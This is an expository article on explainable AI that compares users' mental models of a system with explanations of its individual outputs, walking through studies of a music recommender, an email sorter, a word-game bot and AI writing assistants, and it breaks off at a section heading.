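# What users need to know about an AI system: mental models compared with explanations of individual outputs

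## Mental models and explanations of single outputs

The makers of an AI system can explain it to users by describing how it behaves in general or by giving the reasons for each output. Both practices belong to explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions.

A spam filter shows how an explanation of a single output differs from a mental model. Suppose the filter moves a message to the junk folder with the notice "This message was flagged because of the words 'invoice', 'urgent' and 'transfer'." The user can check these reasons against the message. If it came from their own accountant, the words are harmless and the filter has probably made a mistake. But the user can't tell from the notice whether the filter will also flag the next message about an invoice, or how to prevent that.

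Suppose instead that the settings page has one sentence: "the filter weighs words by how often they appeared in mail you marked as junk". In a simple filter like this, a word that occurs in 30 of every 100 junk messages and 10 of every 100 wanted ones triples the odds that a message is junk, and the filter multiplies the ratios for all the words together. A user who understands only the gist can see that careless clicks on the junk button will make the filter less accurate, and that marking a few genuine bills as wanted will make "invoice" count for less. But the sentence does little to explain a particular message, because dozens of words may have led the filter to mark it as junk and the user cannot see which.

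### Mental models

A user who understands the sentence on the settings page has begun to form a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict its behavior and decide how to act on it. Two works published in 1983 shaped the idea.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued in *Mental Models* (1983) that people understand the world by building inner replicas of how the things that concern them relate to each other. *What are mental models?*, a page by researchers who work on the theory, says that cognitive scientists had until then assumed people reason by the laws of symbolic logic. Johnson-Laird held that someone who understands inflation or a computer has a "working model" of it in the mind. The signs of having one are largely practical, such as knowing what causes the thing, how to control it and how to predict its course. Farnam Street's *The Nature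 of Explanation* reproduces the passage, including his remark that someone who explains a thing provides a blueprint, from which the listener has to build the working model. A blueprint that satisfies one person may be grossly inadequate for another. People can therefore form a wrong mental model even from a good explanation.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished the conceptual model, which a designer or teacher draws up to describe a system accurately, from the mental model that the user has. He watched people use machines and found that their mental models were patchy. People forgot details, mixed up similar devices and had trouble "running" their models to predict what would happen next. Experienced calculator users pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, even on machines that didn't need it. Norman thought this sensible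 enough, since one rule that worked on every machine spared them from remembering which machine was which. A mental model has to work for the user, but it can work even when it is technically wrong.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, divide mental models into two kinds. A functional model covers what a system does in response to which inputs, but not how. A structural model also includes the information and procedure the system uses to reach its outputs. Someone who has noticed that newsletters full of discounts end up as junk, and that the "not junk" button brings them back, has a functional model of the filter. A structural model would include the word counts. A functional model is enough until something breaks. As Kulesza and colleagues point out, knowing how to use a computer does not help a person fix one that will not power on. Structural models are also hard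 to pick up from use alone, according to the UC Irvine course notes *Mental models*, so somebody usually has to teach them.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers why a system gave one particular output, and a global explanation covers how it behaves across all its inputs. Stumpf's lecture slides, *Explainable AI*, trace explanation in AI back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. When a doctor asked Mycin, a medical program of that period, how it had reached a conclusion, Mycin printed the numbered rules it had applied. The program was made of such rules, so the explanation was a direct record of its reasoning.

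A neural network isn't built to be readable and has no such rules to print. Its explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them afterwards. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single input and reports the features that mattered most there. Post-hoc explanations can also be global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. In model distillation, for example, developers train a simpler, readable model to imitate the original across all inputs.

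A stand-in model can misdescribe the original, so explanations vary in quality. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two aspects of that quality, named after terms in formal logic. Soundness is how true an explanation is to the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system it covers ("the whole truth"). If forty words contributed to a junk verdict and the notice lists three of them, the notice is sound but incomplete. If the notice gives a simple rule, such as "messages with 'invoice' and 'urgent' are junk", for a filter that combines many small weights, it is unsound.

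An incomplete explanation can mislead even when every listed item is true, because readers fill the gaps themselves. A user who sees "invoice" in the notice may conclude that every invoice will go to junk. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, treat inferences that go beyond what the explanation conveys as a fault that designers should anticipate. They propose pairing explanations so that one makes up for what the other leaves out.

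### Four things a user may need to do

An explanation can help a user with one of the following needs and do nothing for the others.

- Predict the system. The usual measure is a simulation test, in which a person sees a new input and predicts what the system will output. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, thought such tasks promising for the study of mental models, especially with interviews afterwards.
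- Judge whether one output is right. Researchers measure the accuracy of the person's decisions, and they need to count it separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong.
- Decide when to rely on the system. Here the user chooses which outputs to accept unchecked. The main failure is overreliance, following the system when it is wrong, and the measure is how often that happens. A user can avoid much of it without studying each output, by knowing the error boundary, the line between the kinds of input the system handles well and those it handles badly (some experiments move this line on purpose).
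- Correct the system. A correction is a deliberate change to how the system will behave in future. Dragging one message back to the inbox merely overrides one output, unless the filter learns from it. The measure is the effect of the user's corrections on the system's later outputs.

The separate count matters because overall accuracy can be higher for a user who exercises no judgement. If the filter sorts 90 of 100 messages correctly, a user who accepts every verdict is right 90 times and catches none of the ten errors. A second user who catches six of the errors but wrongly overturns eight correct verdicts is right 88 times. Simulation tests have a similar problem. If nine messages in ten belong in the inbox and the filter mostly puts them there, a person who always answers "inbox" will predict the filter well without understanding how it works.

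Asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for measuring their understanding, though it would be much easier. People tend to overestimate how well they could explain a mechanism, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Norman also met calculator users who doubted knowledge that was complete and correct. And people may have a usable model that they cannot put into words, which is why *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) treats mental models as something for researchers to infer from evidence. Explanations can themselves increase the feeling of understanding. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) mention an earlier experiment in which explanations of why a recommender considered two items similar led participants to believe that they understood it, but nobody measured whether they did. Comfort is misleading in the same way. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data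 Explanation Include?* reports that users preferred summaries because they felt comfortable with them, and warns that ease of use "does not mean adequacy".

Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Is a Process*, point out that a person can pass an objective test without the knowledge it is meant to detect, and that this shows only when the question changes slightly. They recommend a series of probes over any single test. Researchers also disagree about which probes to use. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, free drawing and card sorting, each with its own assumptions about what a mental model is. Two studies that both report "better mental models" may therefore have measured quite different things.

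### How general knowledge and single outputs feed each other

The contrast between the two ways of explaining is less sharp inside a user's head. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, studied people playing a word game with WordBot, a small neural network that gave one-word hints to a secret word. From the design of the system and an analysis of its play, they concluded that an accurate model of such an agent has three components:

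- Overall behaviour. WordBot did not remember earlier rounds and rarely adjusted its hints after a wrong guess.
- What it knows. About 11% of its hints on food were bad, against 35% on places, and it had no knowledge of pop culture.
- Single outputs. Some hints were synonyms of the secret word (29%) and others were antonyms (11%).

Gero and colleagues connect the third component with local explanations, but the two are not quite the same. "It sometimes gives antonyms" is a general fact about how the AI produces individual hints, and players need this sort of fact to make sense of the hint on the screen.

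People's mental models affect how they interpret single outputs, and single outputs can change their mental models. In the first of two studies, 11 participants thought aloud as they played, and they most often remarked on hints that baffled them. When the secret word was revealed at the end of a round, a single odd hint often led them to revise their idea of how WordBot worked. In the second study, 89 people played five or ten rounds online and then answered a survey about their beliefs. Those who won less often were more inclined to believe, wrongly, that WordBot adapted to their guesses and remembered past games. A player with those beliefs will look for meaning in the order of the hints where there is none. Playing ten rounds instead of five made no significant difference to the survey answers, so people learned little from exposure alone. The researchers could not control who won, so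 it is unclear whether better beliefs led to wins or wins led to better beliefs.

WordBot also shows a limit of structural knowledge. The network had access to a database in which Paris is the capital of France and the site of the Eiffel Tower, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". A player who knew about the database would have expected much better hints, and could have corrected that expectation only by seeing the outputs.

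*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) goes further, defining an explanation of one event as successful if the mental model it produces also holds for other instances of the AI's behaviour. By that standard, the junk notice fails if it leaves the user with a false idea of what will happen to the next invoice, even if it was true of the last one.

### The dispute

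One side in the debate holds that users need a general understanding of a system to rely on it sensibly or to correct it. Many systems keep learning from their user after delivery, so Kulesza and colleagues argue that only the user can correct such a system when it goes wrong. To do that deliberately, the user has to know what the system responds to. On reliance, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, cite evidence from research on machinery that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control override it in unsafe situations better than drivers who know only the controls. Users can also make mistakes before the system produces any output, and an explanation of that output would come too late to prevent them. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore,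 a list of files to keep out of a project's shared history, and who may therefore send confidential data to an outside company.

The argument for explaining single outputs starts from the fact that people decide case by case. A user who knows that a filter is right nine times in ten still doesn't know whether it is right about a particular message. If Norman is right that people can barely run their mental models, they may never apply even a correct general account to the case in front of them. Learning a general account also takes attention, which people may not want to give to a system they use once. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what would change the decision. Stumpf gives an example of a local explanation that answers this question: raise your salary by 50,000 and pay your credit card bills on time for three months.

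The slides also present an experiment by LIME's designers that favours this side. They showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, a deliberately bad classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture. At first, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group saw the pictures again without explanations, so some of the change may come from being asked twice. The students also learned a general fact from these single cases, that the classifier relies on snow.

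Neither position works as a rule for all users. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, and adds that the fit depends on who the recipient is and what they want to do. The loan applicant and the owner of the spam filter need to know different things. The remaining dispute is mostly empirical. It concerns whether users can apply general knowledge of a system to a particular output, and whether explaining that output exposes errors or merely makes it more persuasive.

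Rismani and colleagues tested the claim about general knowledge, and their results counted against it. They had 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants write a cover letter under time pressure. One group first watched a video on how to use the assistant; the other group's video also explained how it worked. At a fixed rate, the assistant offered suggestions containing spelling and grammar mistakes that the researchers had planted. The people who had learned how the assistant worked understood it better and found it easier to use, but their letters had more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that they trusted the assistant too much. An earlier pilot with eight people had found the opposite pattern, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed group and 22% of those accepted by the other. The type of mistake also matters, because knowing how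 a language model works wouldn't lead a user to expect bad spelling from it. If anything, it gives the user reason to trust the grammar and be more suspicious of the facts.

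## A music recommender explained before use

In an older experiment, *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza and colleagues asked whether ordinary people could learn how a music recommender chooses songs, and whether knowing this would help them get it to play what they like. Their conclusion was more hopeful than that of Rismani and colleagues.

### The AuPair radio

The researchers built AuPair, a web radio with more than 36,000 songs by about 5,300 artists. A user started a station by naming one artist, and AuPair played songs by similar ones. The user could then steer the station in four ways:

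- rate the current song on a five-point scale
- say what was wrong or right about it, for example that it was too mellow
- set a guideline for the whole station, such as a strong preference for garage rock
- rule out part of the library, such as everything from the 1980s.

All four count as corrections. Users could also look up the tempo or "danceability" that AuPair stored for a song, but AuPair did not explain why it played the song.

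Sixty-two people aged 18 to 35 completed the study, and only one of them knew any computer science. All of them had the same 15-minute lesson in using AuPair. The researchers randomly assigned 30 of them to spend another 15 minutes learning how AuPair extracted features from audio files, where it got its descriptive words (music charts and Facebook pages, among other places) and how it used those words to find similar artists.

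For that last step AuPair relied on tf-idf, a common measure of how informative a word is about a text. In the standard formula, a word's weight is the number of times it occurs in descriptions of an artist, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of artists divided by the number whose descriptions contain the word. Suppose "oldies" occurs in descriptions of 1,000 of the 5,300 artists, and "Merseybeat", the name for the Liverpool sound of the early 1960s, in only 50. The logarithm is then about 1.7 for "oldies" and 4.7 for "Merseybeat", so a user who wants more bands like the Beatles would do better to ask for "Merseybeat". Kulesza and colleagues expected people who understood the mechanism to steer their stations with specific words.

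Everyone then took AuPair home for five days, with instructions to use it for at least two hours and create at least three stations.

### Measuring what people understood

Participants took the same six-question quiz after the tutorial and again on day 5. Each question described a goal, such as getting a station to play more artists like the Beatles, and listed four possible actions. Participants also said how many options they could rule out, which the researchers converted into a confidence value from 1 to 4. They added that value to the score for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one, so totals could range from -24 to +24.

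Someone who gets four questions right, with confidence 4, 3, 3 and 2, and two wrong, with confidence 4 and 1, scores 12 - 5 = 7. Someone else with four right answers at confidence 1 and two wrong ones at confidence 4 scores 4 - 8 = -4. A person who guesses at random, with confidence 1 throughout, can expect about -3.

Penalising confident errors makes sense in a study of wrong mental models. But a six-question test is coarse, since changing one answer from wrong to right at confidence 4 raises the score by 8 points.

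### What people learned from the tutorial and from use

The long-tutorial group scored higher immediately after the lesson (p = .004) and again on day 5 (p < .001). A p-value of .004 means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in a thousand. The results were nearly identical when the researchers ignored confidence and counted only right and wrong answers. Neither group's average changed significantly between the two quizzes. Fifteen minutes of teaching therefore gave people a better mental model, which they still had on day 5.

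The short-tutorial group learned nothing measurable from five days of use but became more confident. Their average rating of how sure they were of their account of AuPair's choices rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The long-tutorial group's average went from 5.6 to 5.3, so by day 5 the two groups were about equally confident, though the long-tutorial group understood AuPair much better.

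WordBot's players had also learned little from extra rounds. Listeners probably learn even less from using a radio station, because they can't tell whether a disappointing song is due to a badly chosen guideline, a gap in the library or a misunderstanding about what "similar" means. Kulesza and colleagues also cite a field study of software that predicted whether office workers were free to be interrupted. Users who met contradictory evidence often tried to fit it into their existing mental model. However, the AuPair paper mentions research on gesture recognition in which people learned the most important aspects of a system by using it repeatedly.

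### Did understanding produce better stations?

Only the listener can judge whether a station suits their taste, so Kulesza and colleagues had no objective measure of success. At the end, they asked participants whether the result had been worth the effort of adjusting AuPair and how satisfied they were with its playlists. They compared the answers with participants' final quiz scores and with their improvement from day 1 to day 5. Here, r is a correlation, which runs from -1 to 1, and R² is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

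| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction in the long- and short-tutorial groups | No significant difference (p = .129) |
| Final understanding and satisfaction | No significant link (R² = .02, p = .272) |
| Improvement and satisfaction | Just short of significance (R² = .06, p = .053) |
| Improvement and finding the effort worthwhile | Weak link (R² = .07, p = .041) |
| Improvement and number of interactions, long tutorial | r = .39, p = .031 |
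| Improvement and number of interactions, short tutorial | r = .01, p = .952 |
| Improvement and time spent with AuPair | r = -.27, p = .032 |

Neither the tutorial nor final understanding predicted satisfaction. Improvement in understanding during the five days predicted how worthwhile people found the effort, but it accounted for only 7% of the variation.

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that people whose mental models improved became better at correcting AuPair. They thought the reverse, that people learned by adjusting it, was unlikely because improvement correlated with interactions only in the long-tutorial group. This argument is weak because the two correlations, .39 and .01, come from groups of about 30 people, and a standard test of the difference between them gives p of about .13. Even if the difference is real, the long tutorial may have prepared people to learn from their adjustments,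 which would produce the same pattern.

The measures also have problems. Average scores stayed flat, so "improvement" consists of individual rises and falls around an unchanged mean, and on such a short quiz many of those could be noise. The count of interactions included asking for the next song. The researchers suggest that people who spent less time were more efficient, but time spent included listening, so these people may have been less keen on the radio. The researchers also ran nine tests of this kind. A strict correction for that number would require p below about .006, and only the correlation between finding the effort worthwhile and being more satisfied (r = .73) met that threshold.

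Satisfaction is a doubtful substitute for accuracy. A user might steer a station perfectly and still dislike it because the library lacked the right music, and at least one participant complained of this. (Pandora, a commercial rival, had more than 80,000 artists.) A more direct test would have given everyone the same goal, such as a station of Merseybeat bands, and counted the songs that fitted.

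The tutorial may have had other benefits. Of the participants who took the long version, 22 of 30 ended the study more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of 32 who took the short version. Kulesza and colleagues tested the 22 of 30 against an even split and found a significant difference (p = .011). Comparing the two groups directly is a fairer test and gives p of about .06. The extra material did not make AuPair feel more mentally demanding. Among the negative adjectives participants picked for it, "confusing" and "overwhelming" stood out in the short-tutorial group, and "simplistic" and "annoying" in the long-tutorial group.

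The study is often cited for more than it found. Mueller and colleagues repeat its conclusion that improvement in people's models was "predictive of their ultimate satisfaction". That conclusion rests on the result with p = .053. Rismani and colleagues write that teaching people the mechanism "led to higher user satisfaction", although the two groups did not differ significantly.

AuPair's users also never received local explanations. The experiment compared general teaching with no explanation at all, so we can't tell whether reasons for each song would have worked as well or better. Kulesza and colleagues suggested that explanations during use might help, and they later built EluciDebug, a message sorter that shows its reasons as people use it.

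### Soundness and completeness

In their 2013 experiment, Kulesza and colleagues studied what an explanation should contain. They built a second music recommender and gave 17 people, none with a background in computer science, paper sheets that explained how it had chosen up to eight songs for them.

The recommender first chose artists, then ranked their songs. Each participant named five artists, and the recommender found the 15 most similar listeners among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm. It picked 20 more artists from what those listeners played. It then took the 25 most popular songs by each of those 20 and ran all 500 through 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. It ranked the songs by how many trees predicted the participant would like them.

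The researchers varied soundness through a sheet headed "Why this song". The soundest version showed a sample of the real trees, a less sound version showed a single tree trained to imitate the 100 trees, and the least sound version used only one feature. They varied completeness by changing how many of the similar listeners they showed and whether they included the recommender's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process.

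| Version | Why this song | Similar listeners | Certainty | Flow chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One imitation tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | Real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | One feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the recommender had chosen it. The mental-model score, on a scale from 0 to 10, was based on the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, including answers to a final questionnaire.

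Three of the four highest scores came from people with the high-soundness, high-completeness sheets, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. Nobody got everything right; the best score was 8.4. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overwhelm people.

Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People with the two most complete versions named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used, compared with 4.3 for the others. They also named fewer features that it did not use, 4.6 compared with 6.3. The flow chart was probably part of the reason. Participants seldom consulted it, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Almost no one was interested in the certainty figure.

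The real trees were sound, but they were hard to read and took more attention. People who had them expressed more than twice as many doubts and questions as the others (7.0 against 3.3 on average). They also went back to earlier song sheets more often, and looked at the flow chart less than people with the one-feature version. People who had the real trees without the flow chart formed some of the worst mental models in the study. They had accurate details of how the recommender chose songs but no overview to fit them into.

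People found the low-soundness explanations easy to read but didn't quite believe them. The three people who trusted their explanations least all had this one-feature version, and one of them couldn't see why loudness kept coming up and nothing else did. Even so, this version had the best balance of perceived benefit over effort.

None of the versions stopped people from filling gaps with guesses. Every participant at some point assumed the recommender had information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs in front of them. One person had read the list several times and still asked whether the computer knew the lyrics.

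Each version had only four or five participants and there were no significance tests, so these results are better treated as suggestions. The scoring also favours more complete sheets, because they give readers more true things to repeat. The fall in false features is harder to explain this way. Participants couldn't correct the recommender, so the study can't show whether their better mental models would have been useful. Those with higher scores were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the songs.

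All four versions mixed general information with reasons for single songs, so the experiment doesn't show which kind works better. Participants consulted the song sheet for almost every recommendation and mostly ignored the general sheets, although the song sheet was also the only one that changed during the session. Later studies also gave recommender users both local and global explanations.

### Does knowing the mechanism change what people do?

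The AuPair study left open whether a belief about a recommender causes people to treat it differently. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player and 657 participants. They told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. In a five-minute session, those told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those told about listening time rated 6.4. A group given no such information fell in between. One sentence about the mechanism is therefore enough to change people's feedback. But the player picked songs at random whatever people did, so the experiment could not show whether informed feedback leads to better recommendations. The results also suggest that a false belief would change people's feedback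 just as easily.

Rismani and colleagues come closest to repeating the AuPair design with a language model, GPT-3.5. Their writing assistant had an Instruction Box in which users could steer its suggestions, much as AuPair's listeners could set guidelines. Of the people who saw a video about how the assistant worked, 79% knew that the software filtered suggestions before displaying them, compared with 21% of the others. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them or wrote instructions, though those who saw the video tended to write more descriptive instructions.

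The better-informed group accepted more of the planted mistakes, .011 per word of the letter against .006 (p = .015). The difference was less certain as a share of all accepted suggestions, 22.6% against 14.6% (p = .084). Two in every five suggestions contained a mistake, so both groups avoided many of them. The better-informed group also had a smaller share of native English speakers, 42% against 67%, and the difference in mistakes per word was no longer significant after adjustment for native language (p = .073). The safest conclusion is that knowing the mechanism did not help people catch these errors, while the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

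A written lesson did no better with school pupils. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some final-year students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong, and adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones.

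Such lessons may lack practice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils in grades 8 and 9, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they fail, and pupils practised judging prompts, checking answers and asking again. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. The researchers supplied a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers were modestly better, scoring 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

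The workshop pupils were not significantly better at telling good prompts from deficient ones. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may instead have made them more likely to act on their doubts. Timetables decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. No group learned the mechanism without the practice, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

Another approach is to let people watch a system learn. Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, had 162 first-year computing students in Finland train a tiny language model in a web browser, choosing its texts and watching its output turn from random characters into something like sentences. The share of students who attributed language models' strange or incorrect output to the training data rose from 13% before the exercise to 38% afterwards. Mentions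 of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly, fell from 37 to 10. AuPair's listeners had also shaped a system for days, but they never saw what it did with their feedback and did not come to understand it. Pope and Tedre had no comparison group, and they measured only how students explained errors, not whether they became better at catching them.

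## A message sorter that users can correct

EluciDebug, the message sorter that Kulesza and colleagues built after AuPair, files messages into folders by topic. Unlike AuPair, it shows users the numbers behind each choice and lets them change those numbers.

The idea behind the sorter appeared in *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010), which described the rules that software learns from its user as a kind of program that the user may have to debug. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants messages from her colleague Bob to go to her "sports" folder if they mention hockey and to her "project" folder if they are about work. If she moves one of Bob's hockey messages to "sports", the software can't determine whether she did so because of Bob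 or hockey. Pointing to the word "hockey" would be quicker than moving enough messages to make the reason clear, which might take until the hockey season is over.

### The principles

In explanatory debugging, the system gives its reasons for a prediction and the user corrects the reasons. Kulesza and colleagues want the system's explanations to be sound and complete without overwhelming anyone. They have four further principles for corrections:

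- Users should be able to make the correction in the explanation itself, so that they needn't carry what they have learned to another part of the screen.
- They should be able to undo it.
- The system should always honour it. Research on thermostats that learn had found that people stop giving feedback if it seems to be ignored.
- The system should show what each correction changed, however little, because people learn from many small adjustments.

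A complete explanation of a complicated model would overwhelm most people, and a simplified one would be unsound. Kulesza and colleagues therefore chose a simple model and started it with only ten words. In their tests, the model sorted messages no better with 50 words.

### How the sorter weighs words

EluciDebug works much like the simple spam filter described earlier. Its method, naive Bayes, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence:

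1. The sizes of the folders give the starting odds. If the hockey and baseball folders hold equally many messages, the odds are 1 to 1.
2. The sorter estimates how common each word is in each folder as (F + p) / T. F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's messages, p is an extra count, usually 1, and T is the sum of F + p over all words. Without the extra count, one word that had never occurred in the hockey folder would reduce the probability of hockey to zero.
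3. For each word in a new message, the sorter divides the hockey estimate by the baseball estimate and multiplies the odds by the result.
4. It converts the final odds into a probability.

Suppose T is the same for both folders. "Goal" occurs 7 times in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder, so with the extra counts it favours hockey by 8 to 2, or 4 to 1. "Season" occurs 3 times in the hockey folder and 7 times in the baseball folder, so it favours baseball by 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. If the starting odds are 1 to 1, a message with both words has odds of 2 to 1 in favour of hockey (1 × 4 × ½ = 2), which is a probability of 2/3. If the baseball folder held twice as many messages and the word ratios stayed the same, the starting odds would be 1 to 2 and the probability would be 1/2.

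Each word has a bar for each topic. A user who thinks that "season" doesn't help identify the sport can drag its hockey bar up to the level of its baseball bar. EluciDebug then raises the extra count for hockey from 1 to 5, as if the word had occurred four more times in hockey messages. The score for "season" is now 8 to 8 (ignoring a slight change in T), and the odds of hockey are 4 to 1, so its probability is 4/5.

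The edit also changes the probabilities for every later message that contains "season". If "season" is the only word in a message that the sorter has counts for, the probability of hockey goes from 1/3 to 1/2. A fixed extra count of 5 would have less effect as the folders filled up, so EluciDebug keeps recalculating the extra count in proportion to the real counts.

### What the screen explains

| Part of the screen | What it covers | What the user can do |
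|---|---|---|
| "Why" panel, with the message's words sized by influence, the folder sizes and the resulting confidence | The selected message | Read it |
| Text of the message, with the sorter's words highlighted | The selected message | File the message under a topic |
| "Important words", with two bars for every word the sorter uses | The whole model | Add, remove or reweight words |
| Word overview | All messages that contain a given word | Try out a word before adding it |
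| Message list, with predictions and confidence | Every message in a folder | See what the last edit changed |

A correction needs both kinds of explanation. Suppose a hockey message is sorted into the baseball folder. The list of important words doesn't show which of them caused the mistake. The "Why" panel does, but it doesn't show how useful the same word is in other messages. It also omits words that aren't in the selected message, so it could not replace the full list. Kulesza and colleagues considered making the panel editable too but did not try it.

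After each edit, arrows show where the sorter's confidence rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted topic has changed. A user who looks through the list can therefore notice when an edit has corrected the predicted topic of one message but made five others wrong.

### The experiment

Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience took part. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, which they could train only by labelling messages as hockey or baseball. Both versions started with five examples of each topic and 1,185 unsorted messages. Participants had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible, and nobody told them how the sorter worked.

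The researchers measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of messages filed under a topic that belong there) and recall (the share of messages on that topic that the sorter files there). Precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.8 give an F1 of about 0.85.

| Average per participant | EluciDebug | Version without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
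| Words added | 34.5 | Not possible |
| Words removed | 8.2 | Not possible |
| Words reweighted | 18.3 | Not possible |
| F1 with the sorter's own word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 recalculated with all words in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

To test understanding, the researchers showed participants three messages about swimming and tennis, told them that a sorter had learned only from these, and asked how it would classify 12 more and why. They graded only the reasons. EluciDebug's users scored much higher on words with no obvious link to a topic, which count only because they occurred in the examples (6.8 out of 8, against 2.8). The groups scored about the same on obvious words. Only EluciDebug's users could see a list of important words during the test, which may explain some of the gap. Few people in either group understood the role of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8), although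 the "Why" panel displayed it with every message.

Stumpf's slides give accuracy as 85% for EluciDebug and 77% for the version without explanations. But that version never used more than ten words, while EluciDebug's users had expanded their lists to about 36. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the scores with all the words in the labelled messages, the group without explanations scored higher. The recalculation ignored the word edits and compared only that group's 182 labels with the EluciDebug group's 47, so it doesn't show that editing did harm. The experiment did not test word edits combined with many labels and a full vocabulary, which might have worked best.

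Each action by an EluciDebug user raised F1 by 0.34 percentage points on average, compared with 0.16 for the other group. Such averages tend to be higher for people who do less, since the first few corrections usually help most. But EluciDebug's users also had equal or better sorters after the same number of actions, which is stronger evidence that word edits save effort when examples are scarce. Word edits may also discourage labelling. Three of EluciDebug's users labelled nothing, and the group averaged 47 labelled messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56.

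Participants who understood the sorter better also had more accurate sorters (ρ = .28, p = .013). This correlation pools the two groups, and EluciDebug's users scored higher on both measures, so it could arise even if understanding didn't make anyone's sorter more accurate. EluciDebug's users also had both the explanations and the word editing, so the experiment can't show which of them led to the higher scores.

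### Explanations without a way to act on them

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback separately. They asked 180 people online to evaluate a system for sorting hockey and baseball emails in their boss's inbox. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in each of 20 emails; the other half saw no explanation. In each half, a third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the sorter's labels, and a third named three words per email that the sorter should use. This sorter was right about 76% of the time. A second experiment, with another 180 people, used one that was right 94% of the time.

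With the weaker sorter, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting. People who got explanations but couldn't give feedback therefore had the worst experience. Explanations had about the same effect whether or not people could give feedback, so the results don't support the researchers' expectation that explanations would frustrate people because they couldn't fix the faults they saw. The complaints were mostly about the sorter's poor choice of words. Some loss of trust is also reasonable when a sorter gets one email in four wrong.

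With the better sorter, neither explanations nor feedback affected frustration. But among people who saw no explanation, those who had to name words trusted the sorter less than those who didn't.

Explanations did not improve the corrections, which is a more awkward result for explanatory debugging. When the researchers applied everyone's feedback after the sessions, the words participants named raised the weaker sorter's accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2%, and their labels raised it to 83.6%. Seeing explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 points. About three quarters of the words participants named were not among the sorter's top three, so they were probably drawing on what they knew about the sports. Explanations may be more useful when a fault is peculiar to the model, such as a misleading word that an outsider would never guess. Participants also never saw the effect of their feedback,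 whereas EluciDebug's design depends on users seeing it.

Many people expected the sorter to improve by itself, a belief that gives users little reason to correct it. Of the 60 people who used the weaker sorter and couldn't give it feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly sort an email it had just got wrong. One explained that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms".

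### When corrections make a model worse

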